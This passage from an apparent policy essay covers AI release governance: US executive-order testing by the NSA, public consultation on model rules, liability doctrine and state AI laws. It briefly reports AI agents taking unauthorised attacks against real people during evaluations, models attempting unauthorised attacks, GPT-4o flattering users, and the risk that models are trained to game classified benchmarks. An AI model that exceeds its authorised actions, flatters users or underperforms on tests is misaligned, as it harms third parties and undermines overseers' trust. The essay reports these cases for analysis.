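Ten days before the suspension, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to set up a new system for testing models. They were to develop classified benchmarks for hacking ability. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide when a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects American military systems.

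The rest is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners.

The 30 days are a maximum, so a company could offer two days and still follow the framework. They also come before the release to partners, which may be long before the public launch. If a developer gives partners the model two months before its general release, officials could have known about a flaw for three months by then. This leaves more time to act on a warning than private evaluators usually get, though the order does not require anyone to act.

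The order covers only hacking. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered model, although CAISI might test it under its separate agreements. CAISI has a small part in the new system. The order gives the Commerce Department a consulting role, through the director of CAISI's parent agency.

The same section includes a disclaimer that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The disclaimer applies only to that section, and the order elsewhere preserves agencies' existing legal powers. The government could therefore reject licensing on 2 June and restrict Fable on 12 June without breaking its own order, though a company could easily have concluded from the disclaimer that no official would be able to stop its launches. The restriction affected Anthropic's customers in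 much the same way as if the company had lost a licence.

The agencies finalised the framework in August but had not published it as of September. Outsiders could not tell whether officials had to share their results with the developer, how quickly they had to respond, or what would happen if they objected to a launch. Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that technology companies signed another agreement on 29 September. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) describes this agreement as voluntary too.

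### A secret threshold

The order appears to let the NSA's director both set the threshold and decide which models cross it. Critics object to one agency doing both, though many regulators do, including the FDA. But drug companies can read the FDA's standards, and its committees usually meet in public. The NSA's benchmarks are classified, and the order requires the agencies to share assessments with developers only "as appropriate". After the dispute over Fable, it is realistic to worry that the director could lower the threshold for a company that had quarrelled with the administration, and that the company might be unable to prove it.

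The NSA also has its own interest in these models. According to Transformer, it was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April, despite the Pentagon's ban. Early access could give the agency a powerful hacking tool a month before other organisations had it. Few people know more about attacking computers than the NSA's staff, which might make its assessments better. But early access might also give the agency a reason to care more about obtaining the model than about delaying its release.

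The case for keeping the benchmarks secret is strong. If developers knew the tasks, they could train their models to do well or badly on them, and the scores would be a poor measure of how dangerous a model was. The British institute keeps details of its methods confidential for a similar reason. The NSA's tasks might also reveal weaknesses it knows about in other countries' systems, or unrepaired ones in American systems.

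This justifies hiding only the questions. The government could announce how many models it had assessed, how many were covered and whether it had objected to a launch, without helping anyone cheat or attack a computer. Security-cleared officials from another agency could serve as the kind of overseers Thompson proposes, with the single job of checking that the NSA had applied the same threshold to every company.

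Britain already publishes more about its testing than the United States does. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists evaluations of GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview. In September 2026 the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. CAISI has recently published assessments of Chinese models such as GLM-5.2, but its findings on the hacking abilities of GPT-5.5 appeared in a short passage of OpenAI's system card. Reported limits on what CAISI may publish could partly explain the difference.

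### Many hands in government

Neither institute can stop a release, and the new framework does not give the NSA that power either. The Commerce Department can come close by restricting foreign access. The people who know most about a model's faults therefore have to warn another agency that can act, much as staff inside a company have to get a warning to the chief executive.

Dividing responsibility among agencies creates a problem of many hands within the government. The NSA designates models, CAISI tests them, Commerce controls exports and the White House negotiates with the companies. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reported that Trump added a new body in October 2026. After a harmful release, each body could plausibly say that another should have acted, and the company could point out that all of them had known about the model. Naming one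 official who must respond to serious test results before a launch would make these excuses much weaker.

At present, nobody has to give reasons to the public. The companies do not have to respond to the institutes' findings, and Commerce did not publish its reasons for suspending Fable. Executive Order 14409 creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company could not use it to demand an explanation from the NSA.

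The suspension most immediately affected Fable's customers, who lost access for nearly three weeks. If the government had wrongly left a dangerous model available, the harm would have fallen on the victims of an attack. In either case, officials would risk little more than criticism, and secrecy reduces that risk too.

Government testers can also cause harm. During a routine hacking evaluation in 2026, AI agents at the British institute took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute disclosed this, and in October it published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had attempted an unauthorised attack. It was more open than Commerce was about Fable, though it was explaining its own mistake and could hardly leave that to others.

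If the fifth group in the hospital case had been the British institute, the hospital might have read about the weakness in the system card, as people could with GPT-5.5. If it had been the NSA, the finding would probably have been classified, and the hospital might never have learned that the government, like the company, knew about the weakness. But the executive order could have helped the hospital before the attack, because it tells officials to make defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate, available to organisations such as rural hospitals. With a month's early access, the hospital's staff might have found and fixed the weaknesses in their computers before criminals could use the model against them.

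## Public comment and public input

No frontier company is known to have asked the public whether it should release a particular model. OpenAI came closest in spring 2025, when it was planning an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). It used a feedback form to ask people which features they wanted and about their experience with other open models, according to *OpenAI to Launch First Open-Weight Language Model Since GPT-2*. OpenAI had already announced that it would release the model, so respondents could influence its design but not the decision to release it.

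In early 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, requested comments on open-weight models in general. OpenAI (2024) was among those who replied.

Companies have instead invited comments on how their models should behave, for example whether a chatbot should write erotica or campaign material. These rules are part of a model's safeguards, so they are partly relevant to the decision to release it. But someone could agree with every rule and still oppose the release because she expects criminals to get around them.

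### GPT-2 in four steps

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, and released only the smallest of four versions. It held back the others because it feared people would use them for fake news, impersonation and abusive posts. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the next nine months, during which OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the largest in November.

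Between releases, OpenAI monitored how people used the versions already available. Staff watched forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate campaigns. They found some people discussing misuse, but these people seemed to lack the skill to carry it out, and such discussion had declined by mid-May. Four outside research groups also studied the model. Cornell's work suggested that each increase in the model's size improved its ability to fool people by less than the last.

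OpenAI treated the public's behaviour as evidence, which is different from asking for the public's opinion. The evidence was incomplete, as OpenAI acknowledged, because state-sponsored groups do not plan their campaigns on open forums.

Students at Brown University built and published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. OpenAI argued in November that withholding GPT-2 no longer offered much protection, since motivated people could copy it. This resembles the excuse Thompson rejects, that someone else would have done it anyway, but in this case the Brown students had already published their model.

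*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reported that staged release remained controversial, though some researchers still recommended it. A staged release can fail quickly. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only through a hosted service, but the weights leaked 12 days later. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access, so that testers would not fear losing access after an unflattering report.

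In 2026 OpenAI again released a model in steps, but officials were better placed than the public to react to the first step. The Standard's *OpenAI set to launch most capable GPT model after delayed rollout* reports that OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners and that the authorities received the partners' details.

### The Model Spec survey

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI published the first version in 2024 to start a public discussion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's "Model Spec" aims to guide AI behavior*. The company reports in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that public feedback has since led to many changes. Staff from several departments approve the final text.

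OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes the company's survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Each participant considered 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. An AI model then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, which the participants had not read, and participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. They disagreed most over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

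OpenAI concluded that people largely agree with the Spec. This may be true, but the 80% agreement between participants and the ranking model is weak evidence for it. OpenAI chose the prompts and generated the answers. The ranking model had also been trained on human preference data, which OpenAI admits probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. Its rankings may have matched participants' choices partly because of that training, regardless of what the Spec required.

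Researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI reviewed these internally. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary, describes some of the results:

- OpenAI adopted a clarification that its models may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic or candidate, as long as it does not manipulate people by exploiting their particular characteristics.
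- It rejected political content tailored to narrower audiences, which many participants wanted, because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale.
- It postponed erotica for consenting adults, which a large share of participants supported, until it had done more research and product work.

OpenAI had good reason not to follow the survey automatically. Participants ranked answers to individual prompts, so they had little reason to consider what would happen if a campaign sent tailored messages to millions of voters. But OpenAI did not ask participants whether its final proposals matched what they had meant.

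OpenAI also noted that participants had judged erotica without considering children's safety or emotional reliance. Less than two months later Altman announced the adult mode, and in January the company's expert council opposed it because of the same two dangers. When a survey favours a product and a council opposes it, a company can cite outside support for whichever choice it prefers.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) released a dataset from the survey with about 15,000 criteria that participants had written or rated for judging answers, which outsiders can use to score a model. In a follow-up study, people preferred the higher-scoring of two answers a little over 60% of the time, so the scores are only a rough guide. OpenAI warns that the criteria represent the participants' views and not its own, so a low score would not show that OpenAI had broken a promise.

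### A constitution by 1,002 Americans

Anthropic tried a more direct method in 2023. It was already training its Claude models with a constitution, a list of principles its employees had compiled for choosing between possible answers. With the Collective Intelligence Project, it asked a sample of American adults to write another. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) reports that 1,002 people contributed 1,127 statements on Polis, an online platform, and cast 38,252 votes on them.

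Polis sorted the voters into two groups by similarity of opinion. For each statement, the researchers multiplied the two groups' rates of agreement, and in effect kept statements that scored at least 0.723. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74 and passes. One with 90% support in the larger group and 50% in the smaller scores 0.45 and fails, even though about three quarters of all participants agree with it. The formula is stricter than a majority vote, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process a kind of majority rule. But the formula does not protect a minority too scattered to form its own group.

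About half of the ideas in the public's constitution matched Anthropic's. The public's put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities. Anthropic trained one small model on each constitution, and the two were about equally capable. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test.

The experiment had little effect on Anthropic's products. Claude kept the constitution that Anthropic's staff had written. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it added a principle on disability rights from the experiment.

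Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* discloses the organisers' judgement calls. Moderators removed statements that they considered irrelevant, technically infeasible or about the product's capabilities instead of its values. One of these was that AI should be kept from people with criminal records. Removing it was reasonable, because a constitution cannot control who opens an account. But deciding who may use a model is part of a release decision, so the moderators removed one of the few opinions directly relevant to release. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not cover companies' governance decisions and might distract people from them.

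Anthropic has since consulted far more people, but on broader questions. Feedbagel's *Anthropic Public Record survey* reports that the company surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025 and found that they wanted accountability from AI companies. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* describes another study, in which an AI interviewer asked 80,508 people in 159 countries what they wanted from AI and what they feared. Anthropic says these interviews help shape how it builds Claude. It has also begun talks with philosophers, clergy and civic leaders, which it hopes "might inform" Claude's constitution.

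A larger study may have no more influence than a smaller one. Anyone can compare the text that 1,002 people produced in 2023 with Anthropic's own, but outsiders would struggle to trace what changed because of the 80,508 interviews.

### The duty to answer

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 normally requires a US government agency to publish a proposal for any binding rule, let anyone comment on it, and explain the final rule. Courts also require the agency to answer significant comments, roughly those that could change the rule if they were correct. People harmed by the rule can sue, and if the agency ignored a significant comment, a court can strike the rule down or order the agency to reconsider.

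The agency may disagree with every commenter, but it must answer serious objections with replies that will hold up in court. In drafting a reply, its staff may discover that they have no adequate answer while the agency can still change the rule. Unlike the invitation to comment, the duty to answer requires the agency to justify its decision, which Bovens found missing from consultation. The court can then judge that justification and impose consequences.

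In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. The agency received more than 22 million comments and went ahead with the repeal. Santa Clara County in California had warned that the repeal could endanger public safety because emergency services rely on the internet. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld most of the repeal but found that the FCC had not dealt properly with public safety and two other issues.

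The court left the repeal in force while the FCC reconsidered these issues. In 2020 the FCC explained its reasoning, as it was required to, and kept the repeal. Even so, one county's argument had more legal effect than millions of messages that only took a side.

### Fake comments and AI

Most of those comments were fake. Letitia James, New York's attorney general, reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them used the names of people who did not exist or had not agreed to send them. The broadband industry had funded a campaign that produced about 8.5 million of the fake comments, in favour of repeal. A 19-year-old college student had submitted more than 7.7 million against repeal, using software that made up names and addresses.

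AI makes fake comments harder to spot because each one can be different. In October 2019, shortly before OpenAI released the largest GPT-2, Harvard student Max Weiss used GPT-2 to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme. They made up more than half of the comments the government received. People did no better than chance at telling them from real ones. Weiss told officials what he had done and withdrew the comments. OpenAI was monitoring forums for misuse at the time, but would probably not have noticed a less honest person doing the same thing.

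Fake comments are easy to produce, and they make the count worthless if officials treat comments as votes. Authorship matters less if officials have to answer the arguments, because a machine-written objection can still be sound. Invented evidence is a bigger problem, because an official might reasonably give weight to a nurse's account of what happened when her hospital lost its internet connection, and AI can invent thousands of such accounts. Officials could also miss an important argument among a large number of varied ones. They can use AI to sort the comments, but if it misfiles a serious objection, nobody may answer it.

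Companies avoid being flooded with comments by recruiting their participants. But OpenAI also used AI to compare participants' rankings with its Model Spec, and to propose and test some of the changes to it. It conceded that a process with many automated parts "may not offer enough legitimacy", because people find such parts harder to interpret.

### Speaking for the public

Public input may allow a company to present its own choice as the public's. Huang and colleagues avoided claiming that their participants spoke for the American public. OpenAI's announcement that people "largely agree with the Spec" is more open to this criticism, because OpenAI designed the questions and decided which answers to act on. Some readers might conclude that the public had approved the models as well as the Spec.

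OpenAI believes the Spec gives the public a standard for telling whether odd behaviour is "a bug or a feature". When a GPT-4o update began flattering users in April 2025, the Spec already had a rule against flattery, so users could accuse OpenAI of breaking it. The Spec also commits OpenAI to optimising ChatGPT's answers for users' benefit and not for revenue.

But OpenAI can rewrite the standard, and it admits its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised the document around five broad values in October 2026, to help models use judgement in situations their instructions do not cover. This may improve the models, but it is harder to prove that a model showed poor judgement than that it broke a specific rule.

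OpenAI's published rules would give the public this standard even if the company had consulted nobody. Consultation adds to it when a company also publishes what people asked for and why it refused. In August 2025 OpenAI said that erotica needed more research, so when Altman promised in October to allow it in December, anyone could ask what research had been done since August.

The advice from these exercises is more public than the advice from most testing or advisory boards, because both companies published their data. The exercises do worse on the other checks. No participant could stop a release, OpenAI gave its reasons voluntarily, and many of the people who bear the consequences of a bad rule were not surveyed.

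A company could apply the American procedure to a release by publishing its plan and test results a month ahead and promising to answer significant comments before launch. It would have to withhold details that could help attackers, and commenters could not try the model. No one could sue over a poor answer unless a law or contract allowed it. But the hospital in the invented case could have asked whether any tester had got past the safeguards against hacking. The company would then have had to disclose the fifth group's warning, refuse to answer in public, or lie.

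## How the law assigns responsibility after consultation

Outside advice can help either side of a lawsuit. If the hospital in the invented case sued, the fifth group's letter would probably be its best evidence, and the company would answer with the other four groups' reports. Much depends on who is suing whom, because the rules that protect directors from shareholder lawsuits do little to protect the company from a lawsuit by a hospital.

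### Directors who rely on experts

A reliance defence protects a decision-maker who relied in good faith on competent advice. The best-known American version is section 141(e) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, which matters here because OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware companies. Directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on company records, staff reports or outside experts. For an outside expert, the director must also reasonably believe that the subject is within the expert's competence, and the company must have chosen the expert with reasonable care. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law* (2018) describes good faith as the most important and trickiest of these conditions.

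In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), a case about a Disney executive's severance pay, Delaware's Supreme Court listed ways to defeat the defence. Shareholders can show, for example, that the directors did not rely on the expert, or that the problem was so obvious that overlooking it was grossly negligent, whatever the expert advised. A biology tester's clean report would not protect directors in a dispute about hacking. Four clean reports on hacking would offer more protection, but not to directors who knew that a fifth group had broken the safeguards in two days and never asked why the other four had not.

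The statute protects members of the board and its committees but does not list officers. A chief executive who is also a director is therefore protected when she votes on the board, but it is unclear whether she is protected when she approves a release as an executive.

Section 141(e) does not protect the company either, because it only helps directors whom the corporation or a stockholder accuses of breaching their duties. Directors owe the corporation and its stockholders duties of loyalty and care, as the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains. The hospital is not a stockholder, and it would sue the company for negligence. A company can be negligent through its staff even if every director acted properly.

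Directors may also be only partly protected. Skadden (2014), a law firm, warned of this after the *Rural Metro* case, in which an investment bank advised an ambulance company on its sale while hoping to earn fees from financing the buyer. The Delaware Court of Chancery found that the directors had breached their duties, although the bank had misled them. The court held that section 141(e) could spare such directors from paying damages, but not from a harmful public finding. It later ordered the bank to pay about $76 million, so an adviser with a hidden interest can bear more of the cost than the people it advised.

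It is also uncertain how far the defence covers directors with a personal interest in the decision. *Reinterpreting Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law* (Uebler, 2020) argues that the defence should cover them, provided they relied on the advice reasonably and in good faith.

Most directors rarely need the defence against a claim of mere carelessness, because Delaware lets a company's charter remove directors' liability to pay damages for breaching the duty of care, and many companies have done this, according to Potter Anderson's *The Omnipresent Specter of the Duty of Good Faith*. A charter cannot excuse bad faith, so a director's main worry is evidence that she knew about a danger and deliberately did nothing, which a written warning might provide.

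### Testing as evidence of reasonable care

California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill" (California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, *SB 813*, 2026). A developer can use outside testing as evidence that it took ordinary care. That evidence is stronger if the testers were competent, had enough time, and saw the company fix what they found.

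Judge Learned Hand gave a rough formula for reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Failing to take a precaution is negligent if the precaution's burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, times the size of the loss, L. Suppose that delaying a release by a month would cost the company $50 million and prevent an attack that would cost its victims $500 million. In the earlier example, the executive put the chance of an attack at 4% without a test, 1% after a clean report and 31% after a warning.

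| What the executive knows | Expected loss from releasing now | Cost of a month's delay | Is releasing now negligent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | $20 million | $50 million | No |
| Clean report | $5 million | $50 million | No |
| Warning | $155 million | $50 million | Yes |

The formula also applies to the decision whether to test. A company that tests and waits when warned has an expected cost of 0.9 × $5 million plus 0.1 × $50 million, or $9.5 million, compared with $20 million if it releases the model untested. Any test that costs less than $10.5 million is therefore worth running, and a company that skips it is negligent. Juries seldom see figures this exact, but they can follow the reasoning.

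Courts treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the court held a tug company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, although few tugs carried them. By that logic, a developer could not fully defend a three-day test by showing that no other company allowed more time.

Complying with regulations is likewise usually evidence of care but not a complete defence, because regulations often set only a minimum. The main exception is when federal law overrides state law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that the FDA's approval of a heart catheter blocked a patient's state-law claims, because Congress had barred states from adding their own requirements for medical devices. Congress had not done so for drugs, so a year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the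 court let a musician who had lost her arm after an injection keep her award, even though the FDA had approved the drug's label. AI developers have no approval of either kind, because the government institutes that test models decline to certify them and testing under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary.

### Proposals to protect verified developers

Several American bills would have given outside verification more legal weight. The first version of California's 2025 bill SB 813 would have let private organisations certify AI developers. According to the law firm Pillsbury, certification would have given a developer a defence in lawsuits over injuries and property damage, unless the harm resulted from intentional misconduct. A chief executive who recklessly ignored a tester's letter would not necessarily have intended any harm, so certification might have defeated the hospital's claim.

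The bill stalled that year. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that the bill's sponsor, the nonprofit Fathom, planned to change the type of legal protection in a new version. The Senate's January 2026 summary of the bill listed no legal protection, although an old cost estimate still mentioned one. Lawyers for consumers opposed the bill, and so did the industry group TechNet, which complained that it lacked "clear incentives".

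Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much weaker version of SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) does not require any developer to hire a verification organisation, and it gives a state agency until January 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as one. A verifier may accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses if the payment does not depend on the result. In a lawsuit over harm, the fact that an audit took place under the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

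Under that wording, the company can point out that it volunteered for an audit, and the hospital can use whatever the auditor found. But the clause makes the fact that someone performed an audit relevant, and a jury might give a company credit for this without learning how little the auditor saw. Newsom also signed AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

Ohio's House Bill 628 would give companies much more protection. According to *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis* (Maisva, 2026), courts would presume that the company behind a verified model was not liable for a harm the verifier had checked for. To overcome the presumption, a victim would need clear and convincing evidence that the company had, for example, behaved recklessly, hidden a newly discovered risk from the verifier or ignored a correction the verifier had ordered. The victim would also have to prove that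 this conduct led to the injury.

In the hospital case, the company would lose this protection if it had concealed the fifth group's letter from the verifier and the hospital could prove that the concealment led to the attack. If the company had shown the verifier the letter and the verifier had still allowed the release, the hospital would have to prove recklessness. That would be harder because an independent expert had judged the risk acceptable. The hospital might recover nothing, even though the company and the verifier had both known about the weakness.

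The attorney general would still have to revoke the verifier's licence if a model it had verified caused a serious harm that the verifier was meant to prevent. This gives an adviser an unusually strong reason to be careful, although revoking the licence would not compensate a hospital for damage to its computers. The Ohio House's *House Bill 628* page showed the bill still in committee in May 2026.

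SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have protected developers from liability if they published a safety protocol and a report on each new model, unless they caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer could also have complied by agreeing to let a federal agency test its models, whatever the tests found. The protection covered only disasters, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, so a negligent developer could have been liable for seriously injuring ten people but not for seriously injuring a hundred.

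OpenAI backed SB 3444, while Anthropic supported a rival bill. Experts told Fortune (2026) that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass, and it was still in committee in April, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026). Illinois enacted an audit law instead that summer.

Other schemes are at an earlier stage. Virginia has ordered a study of verification organisations, according to Fathom (2026), and Connecticut's legislature has passed a voluntary pilot. In Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan drafted a bill that would require audits of large developers every six months. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the bill would also protect the auditors from liability. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the audit provisions as a separate bill in July 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

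Supporters of legal protection can argue that it gives companies a reason to invite scrutiny that might otherwise only create evidence against them. But victims lose compensation, and the scrutiny may be less rigorous, since a company would want the most lenient verifier that still qualified. California's compromise avoids most of these problems but also removes most of the incentive for companies to take part.

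### Warnings that prove knowledge

In a lawsuit each side can demand relevant documents from the other, so the hospital could soon obtain the fifth group's letter despite a confidentiality agreement. Companies sometimes hire investigators through their lawyers to try to keep the findings privileged, but this does not always work. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over an outside report on its data breach, even though a law firm had commissioned it.

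The letter would help the hospital. The company would probably argue that the criminals, not the company, caused the damage. That argument is much weaker when a tester has described the same kind of attack in writing, because a foreseeable crime does not usually excuse a company's carelessness. The letter also shows that the company could have taken the precaution of waiting a month.

It could even lead to punitive damages, which courts add to the victim's compensation to punish the defendant. California requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and malice includes despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), an appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages for a teenager burned in a Ford Pinto. Ford's own crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was vulnerable, and its managers had gone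 ahead without making inexpensive improvements.

California makes a company pay punitive damages only if an officer, director or managing agent took part in the misconduct, authorised it or approved it afterwards. The chief executive's knowledge therefore matters more than a junior engineer's. Sending every serious warning to senior executives improves the decision but also makes it easier to win punitive damages against the company, so a company worried mainly about lawsuits might prefer that warnings not reach them.

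### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that the company moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google, squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week, and that Sam Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time for red-teaming. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Fortune (2025) that the case would be about whether OpenAI and Altman had rushed a dangerous product to market.

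*Raine v. OpenAI, First Amended Complaint* names Altman as a defendant, along with up to ten unidentified employees and ten unidentified investors. An executive can be liable for a company's wrongs if he personally took part in them, but not merely because of his position. The claim that Altman himself overruled the testers could therefore be important. The complaint also includes a claim of strict product liability, under which a company can be liable for a defective design even if it was careful, so good testing is not a complete defense.

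Staff who ask for more time give a vaguer warning than the fifth group did. The family may have to show that longer testing would have revealed how the model treated a suicidal teenager. But another month of the same tests might have found nothing relevant, since OpenAI still had no standard launch test for flattery a year after launching GPT-4o. The complaint partly addresses this difficulty by alleging, according to the law firm Tyson & Mendes, that OpenAI already knew the model's humanlike features would endanger minors without safeguards.

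OpenAI disputes the claims. Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* reports that the company blamed unauthorised use, citing terms that bar unsupervised minors and conversations about self-harm. The company also said that ChatGPT had urged Raine to seek help more than 100 times. Edelson replied that OpenAI had ignored the evidence that it launched GPT-4o without full testing.

The San Francisco court where the Raines sued began coordinating similar cases in February 2026. One of these also alleges that OpenAI bypassed meaningful safety testing, according to the Tech Justice Law Project. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported 33 coordinated lawsuits by 1 December. On the same day, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026) described the families as still finding out whether the law can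 hold the company responsible.

### Directors who ignore red flags

Shareholders can also sue directors for failing to supervise the company. The rule comes from *In re Caremark* (1996), a Delaware case about a healthcare company whose employees had allegedly paid doctors for referrals. Directors can be liable if they made no real attempt to set up a system for learning about serious problems, or if they had such a system and consciously ignored the evidence it gave them, which lawyers call red flags. Either way, the shareholders must prove bad faith, and most of these claims fail.

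Directors can be sued over a risk they never heard about if they had no process for monitoring it. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court allowed a suit to proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had spread listeria and killed three people. Managers had repeatedly received positive tests for the bacteria, but board minutes recorded no discussion of them, and the board had no process for monitoring food safety. An AI company's board would be in a similar position if it never heard from outside testers.

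If the fifth group's letter had reached the board, the claim would be that the directors ignored its warning. In 2019 the Court of Chancery allowed a similar claim to proceed against the directors of Clovis Oncology. They had allegedly done nothing after seeing signs that managers were breaking a clinical trial's rules by exaggerating how well an experimental cancer drug worked. In 2023 the same court held that officers also have a duty of oversight, so a chief executive who leaves the board can still face such a claim.

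A *Caremark* claim usually requires the company to have broken the law. Delaware judges have been reluctant to hold directors liable for lawful business risks that turned out badly, and releasing a risky model may be lawful. But newer AI laws make this limit less important. California requires the largest developers to comply with their own published safety frameworks, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) notes. A tester who warns that such a developer is about to break its framework is therefore also warning of a legal violation.

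Any money from such a suit normally goes to the company. After two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people, the insurers of Boeing's directors paid Boeing $237.5 million to settle a *Caremark* claim. The hospital would gain nothing from a similar settlement, though the suit might force the company to disclose the minutes.

### What AI laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also report their own assessments and how far they involved outside evaluators, though they don't have to involve any. In its framework for complying with the law, OpenAI accordingly says it "may solicit" outside input.

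The act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that reported five outside tests and concealed a serious objection might break this rule, but only if the objection concerned a catastrophic risk. Such risks involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An attack that shut down one hospital's computers would probably not meet that threshold.

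New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, went further by prohibiting the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That rule would have let a regulator challenge the release decision itself. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December on condition that legislators amend it, and the 2026 amendments removed the prohibition and brought the act much closer to California's. It takes effect in January 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that developers must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and that penalties for repeated violations reach $3 million.

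Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audits and the duty to have a safety framework begin in January 2028, a year after the law's disclosure and whistleblower rules (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Both apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each audit report must describe any significant failure to comply, assess whether the developer has given senior staff enough authority over compliance, and carry the lead auditor's signature. State officials can read the report, and the public gets a summary.

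*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that the auditor checks whether a company follows its own rules, so a company with lenient rules can pass easily. An annual audit may also come months after a release. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, according to Rewind 93.5, an Illinois radio station, so the hospital could not sue under it.

Europe's written requirements are more demanding. The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commits signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models. Signatories are exempt if a model is no riskier than one already assessed, or if they looked early for a suitable evaluator and found none. The code gives 20 working days as an example of adequate time for most evaluations, compared with the three days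 Apollo had with GPT-6 Astra.

Before launch, a signatory must also send the European Commission's AI Office a report justifying its decision. The report includes any available reports from the outside evaluators and explains whether and how outside input affected the decision. Of these rules, this one comes closest to guaranteeing that someone outside the company will read the fifth group's letter and be able to demand a better answer.

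| | Outside evaluation | Who sees the results | Who must take responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Optional | Public, in the developer's summary | The company |
| New York's RAISE Act | Optional | Public, in the developer's summary | The company |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Annual compliance audit | State officials; public summary | The company, with a signature from the lead auditor |
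| EU code of practice | Required, with exceptions | AI Office; limited public summary | The company, which must assign defined roles to executives and oversight bodies |

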